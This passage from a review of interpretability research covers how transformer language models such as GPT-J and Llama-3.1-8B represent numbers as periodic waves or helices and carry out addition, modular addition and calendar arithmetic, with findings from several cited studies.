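Without long waves in the MLP layers, the model missed by 10, 50 or 100 but still got the last digit right. Without short waves in the attention layers, it missed by less than 6. Zhou and colleagues concluded that the MLP layers mainly estimate the size of the answer, while attention mainly does the modular addition.

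The last row of the table weakens the second half of that conclusion. Removing the short waves from attention causes a drop of 21 percentage points, and removing them from the MLP layers causes a drop of 2, but removing them from both causes a drop of 73. The MLP layers can evidently make up for much of the loss in attention. A late attention layer may also just pass on waves that an earlier MLP layer formed, which cannot happen in a one-layer transformer because attention comes first.

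The waves came from pretraining. GPT-2-XL trained from scratch on the same questions had no waves. It reached 94.4% accuracy, and its wrong answers were often off by one. GPT-2-small reached only 54% when trained from scratch, but 100% when Zhou and colleagues gave it pretrained number embeddings and kept them fixed.

They found similar waves in GPT-J and Phi-2, which they had prompted with examples but not fine-tuned. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 they could examine only the answers, and every error was a multiple of 10. That is weak evidence of waves, because a model that looked up the last digit in a table would also be wrong only by multiples of 10.

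### The helix in GPT-J

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) studied the pretrained models GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B without fine-tuning them. On sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, the models were right 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of the time, respectively. Kantamneni and Tegmark described the vector for a number a as a weighted combination of nine functions: a itself, and a cosine and a sine for each of the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. They called this shape a helix because it combines circles with a straight line.

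To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, the researchers changed the first number in a sum, ran the model, and replaced the new number's vector with the helix's prediction for the original number. On average, this raised the logit of the original answer by up to 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real vector and 3.09 for a polynomial with as many terms. The helix's circles without its straight line gave 6.83, so the circles account for most of the effect.

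They then traced the calculation through GPT-J's 28 layers:

1. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to the last token.
2. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for a + b.
3. The MLPs in layers 19 to 27 read that helix and raise the logit of the answer.

Twenty of the 448 attention heads account for 84% of the heads' combined effect, and 11 MLP layers account for 95% of the MLPs' effect. About 1% of the neurons are enough for 80% of the prompts. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced these neurons' preactivations with fitted waves, the model kept roughly 75% of the performance it had with the real preactivations.

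This fit is much more flexible than the simple-neuron model, which has only a frequency, two phases and a height for each neuron. It has 27 adjustable numbers per neuron: three linear terms, plus a height and a shift for each wave in a, b and a + b at each of the four periods. Waves in a + b are expected in GPT-J's later layers, because earlier layers have already computed the sum. The closest counterparts to a one-hidden-layer MLP are therefore the MLPs in layers 14 to 18, whose neurons respond mainly to waves in a and b.

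Kantamneni and Tegmark call the method the Clock, mainly because all three models form a helix for a + b. But the Pizza and Gromov's formula also produce waves in a + b, so a helix for the sum isn't enough to distinguish these methods. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that GPT-J uses the same trigonometric identities as Nanda and colleagues' transformer, but they could not isolate the step that turns the two input helices into the helix for the sum.

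The helix for a + b also explained less of Llama-3.1-8B's behaviour. The researchers suggest that the model's gated MLPs, in which each neuron multiplies two values, may allow other methods of addition.

### Partial rules and lookup tables

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues had already examined GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with two Llama 3 models, and reached a different conclusion. They argue that these models use a "bag of heuristics", a collection of partial rules, rather than a single algorithm or memorised answers. One neuron in Llama3-8B, for example, is active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of those results.

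The attention heads and MLP layers that Nikankin and colleagues identified in Llama3-8B account for 96% of its performance, measured by the correct answer's logit. About 200 neurons per MLP layer are enough. They matched 91% of these neurons to at least one type of rule, counting a match when the prompts that most strongly activated a neuron overlapped by more than 60% with those the rule predicts. They recognised no pattern in the remaining 9%. Removing all neurons of one type lowered accuracy on the prompts covered by that rule by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%.

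They call Fourier features a partial view of this mechanism, but the two descriptions overlap. The rule "the first number is even" is exactly a constant plus a wave of period 2. Gromov's MLP is also a collection of neurons that each slightly raise the logits of many answers, and only their sum identifies the right one. The difference is that a single formula generates all of Gromov's neurons, whereas the rules in Llama3-8B include number ranges and sometimes fail on prompts they should cover.

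Lookup tables can also produce periodic patterns. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced circuits inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model from Anthropic. According to a review of the paper, the model adds with learned heuristics and features that work like entries in a lookup table. One such feature is active when the inputs end in 6 and 9, and promotes answers that end in 5.

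A lookup-table entry for "ends in 6" repeats every ten numbers, so its Fourier transform contains waves of periods 10, 5, 3.3, 2.5 and 2. The periods that Zhou and colleagues found in GPT-2-XL are four of these five. So a spectrum alone cannot show whether a model adds angles or looks up digits.

### Waves without usable structure

*Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), by largely the same group as the GPT-2-XL work, shows that waves can be even less informative. It reports peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in the number embeddings of every pretrained model examined, including older word embeddings that are not transformers. Just counting how often each number occurs in the training text gives the same peaks.

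They then tested whether a linear classifier could read a number's remainder from its embedding, scoring the result from 0 (chance) to 100 (perfect). For remainders modulo 10, a transformer with 300 million parameters scored 85. An LSTM, an older recurrent design, scored at chance on the same data, although its embeddings had a stronger wave of period 10. Fu and colleagues proved that a peak in the spectrum is necessary for reading off the remainder but not sufficient, because other variation among the embeddings can hide the wave.

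They include Nanda and colleagues among those who inferred modular structure from spectra. The criticism applies to plots of embeddings, but Nanda and colleagues also removed the waves and measured how much worse the model performed. Their training data also had no such differences in how often numbers occur, because they drew the training pairs at random from a complete table.

Fu and colleagues also trained transformers from scratch on ordinary addition. When the numbers had up to nine digits and were split into three-digit tokens, the embeddings developed clear waves, and the scores for remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10 were near-perfect. When every number fitted into one token, the scores stayed near chance, and the frequencies varied with the optimiser and the random initialisation.

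Splitting numbers into several tokens turns ordinary addition into modular addition, because each output token is the sum of two input tokens and a carry, modulo 1,000. When the sum fits in a single token, it never wraps around, which may explain why GPT-2-XL developed no short waves when Zhou and colleagues trained it from scratch.

### Months, weekdays and hours

Calendar questions are a more direct test, because they require modular addition in ordinary language. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model computes 6 + 8 = 14 by ordinary addition and converts 14 to February in later layers, even though it represents months on a circle and so could have added angles modulo 12.

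Feucht and colleagues showed this by moving activations between prompts. They searched for a small set of directions that carry the result at layer 18, then copied the activations along those directions from a months question into an ordinary addition prompt. In over 60% of cases the model answered with the sum from the months question, such as 14, or with that number plus 100. It also distinguished 9 from 21, although both correspond to September. The circle of answer months appeared at the last token only in layers 22 to 25, after the addition.

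In layer 18, 28 neurons (0.2% of the MLP) account for most of the MLP's effect on addition. Switching them off lowered accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in that MLP lowered it only to 86%. The 28 neurons fall into clusters with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each cluster writes to directions with the same period as its activations. These clusters resemble the frequency clusters in small networks, but their periods suit decimal numbers.

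The neurons in Llama-3.1-8B work differently from Gromov's, which apply a nonlinear function to a single total. Each Llama neuron computes two values, applies a nonlinear function to one and multiplies the result by the other. On the calendar tasks, in about 17 of the 28 neurons, each value depends on a different input. If both values are waves of the same frequency, this multiplication directly produces a wave in the sum of the inputs.

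Gromov's formula has one input table for each number, so it needs a second pair of tables to describe such a neuron. On ordinary addition, all 28 neurons read both numbers with both values.

Feucht and colleagues did not work out how the model turns 14 into February. For weekdays, the internal sums were shifted by four, which they could not explain. The model did poorly when they asked it directly for sums modulo 7, 12 or 24, so its success with calendars does not come from a general ability to add modulo any number.

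### A recurrent transformer trained on modular sums

*Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning* (Altabaa, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies a transformer that does learn true modular addition, as one step of a larger task. The network receives a list of linked equations modulo 23, such as x₇ + x₄₂ = x₂₃, and has to find the value of every variable. It applies the same two layers repeatedly, and each pass solves equations whose input values are already available. Altabaa and colleagues trained it on lists with up to 32 variables and tested it on lists with up to 128. The network they analysed, the best of several random starts, found the value of every variable in 99.98% of the larger test problems.

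They gave it equations with three summands x, y and z and varied the names and values separately. In each pass, the first attention layer copies the variables' names to the position of the answer. The second uses the names to find the values and copies those. The last feedforward (MLP) layer then adds the values modulo 23.

This layer's input is mainly the sum of three vectors, one for each value. Vectors from different positions are nearly orthogonal, so each summand has its own input table. The layer therefore computes its preactivations as an MLP with separate input tables does. Gromov's formula and Li and colleagues' extension to longer sums both use this arrangement.

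To follow the addition, Altabaa and colleagues tried all 23³ = 12,167 combinations of values for x, y and z and applied a three-dimensional Fourier transform. A component with the same frequency in x, y and z is a wave in x + y + z. These components were larger in the layer's output than in the preactivations, while the constant term, which dominated the preactivations, was smaller.

That constant may be necessary for the calculation. Suppose a ReLU neuron adds three waves of the same frequency without a constant, so its preactivation is x = cos A + cos B + cos C. Its output is x/2 + |x|/2 when x is positive and when it is negative. Shifting all three waves by half a turn reverses the sign of x but leaves |x|/2 unchanged. The same shift reverses the sign of cos(A + B + C), so |x|/2 cannot contain that wave. The x/2 part doesn't contain it either, because it is only a sum of the three original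 waves. A constant breaks this symmetry. With two summands the problem doesn't arise, because the shift leaves cos(A + B) unchanged.

The network also made most of its errors in the addition step. Of 40 errors in about 23,000 test problems with 128 variables, 30 arose in the feedforward layer and 10 in the attention layers.

### Parts of the MLP description in larger models

| Part of the description | GPT-J | Llama-3.1-8B | Recurrent transformer |
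|---|---|---|---|
| One frequency per neuron | Not required by the fits, which allow four periods | Yes, for the 28 neurons in layer 18 | Not tested by totals for a whole layer |
| Same frequency at input and output | Often, in neurons that read the sum | Yes, for the same 28 neurons | Not tested by totals for a whole layer |
| Output phase equal to the sum of the input phases | Not tested by the fits, which stop at the preactivations | Indirect evidence from whole clusters | Not tested by the sizes of the waves |
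| Source of the wave in the sum | MLPs in layers 14 to 18, by an unknown step | Gated neurons in layer 18 | Last feedforward layer |

The indirect evidence on phases comes from a worked example, "four hours after 18:00". Feucht and colleagues drew each neuron's output as an arrow on the circle for its period. Within each of the periods 2, 5, 10 and 20, the arrows sum to an arrow that points towards 22. The phase rule would produce this result, but so could neurons that deviate from the rule individually if their deviations cancel out.

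Kantamneni and Tegmark came closest to testing the formula directly when they replaced preactivations. A full test would also have to replace the output weights with cosines whose phases are determined by the input phases, as *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* did for small MLPs.
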